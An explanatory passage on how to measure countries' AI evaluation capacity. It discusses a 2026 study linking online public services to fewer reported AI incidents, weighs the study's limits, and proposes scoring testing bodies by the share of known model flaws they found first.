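A body that improves its testing will usually find more flaws, so a simple count of problems could make a capable state look dangerous. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compared each of ten democracies with itself from 2016 to 2024 and found a pattern closer to the opposite for capable administrations. When a country's online public services improved, the chance of any AI incident there appearing in a public database the next year tended to fall. A rise of 0.1 on the UN's index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a drop of about 10 percentage points in that chance.

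The evidence is thin. The main result rests on 80 yearly observations and is statistically significant only at the 10% level. A second method gave a clearer result but could use data from only six of the countries. The analysis found no clear link with the rate of incidents per person. It also allows for only a steady trend over time, so a sudden worldwide jump in AI use could have distorted the results.

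Even if the pattern is real, capable administrations may be preventing failures, or they may be dealing with them so quietly that journalists never hear of them. The data can't show which. Niu leans towards the second explanation and points to Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Both countries had highly digital governments, and in both cases the harm built up for a long time before it got much public attention. But two scandals chosen because they became famous can't show how often a lack of reported failures hides harm.

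The study also measures online services, which are very different from a team of model testers. Smooth administration may reduce the number of public incidents, but good testing should uncover more problems. Incident counts therefore shouldn't affect a country's score for evaluation capacity.

A better measure would be the share of known flaws that a testing body found before anyone else. Suppose 50 serious flaws are known in the models one body tested, and it found 40 of them first. In the models a second body tested, 10 are known, and it found 5 first. The first body found eight times as many flaws, but its share was 80%, against 50% for the second. The comparison is fair only if outsiders searched equally hard in both cases, so it works best when the two bodies have tested the same models.
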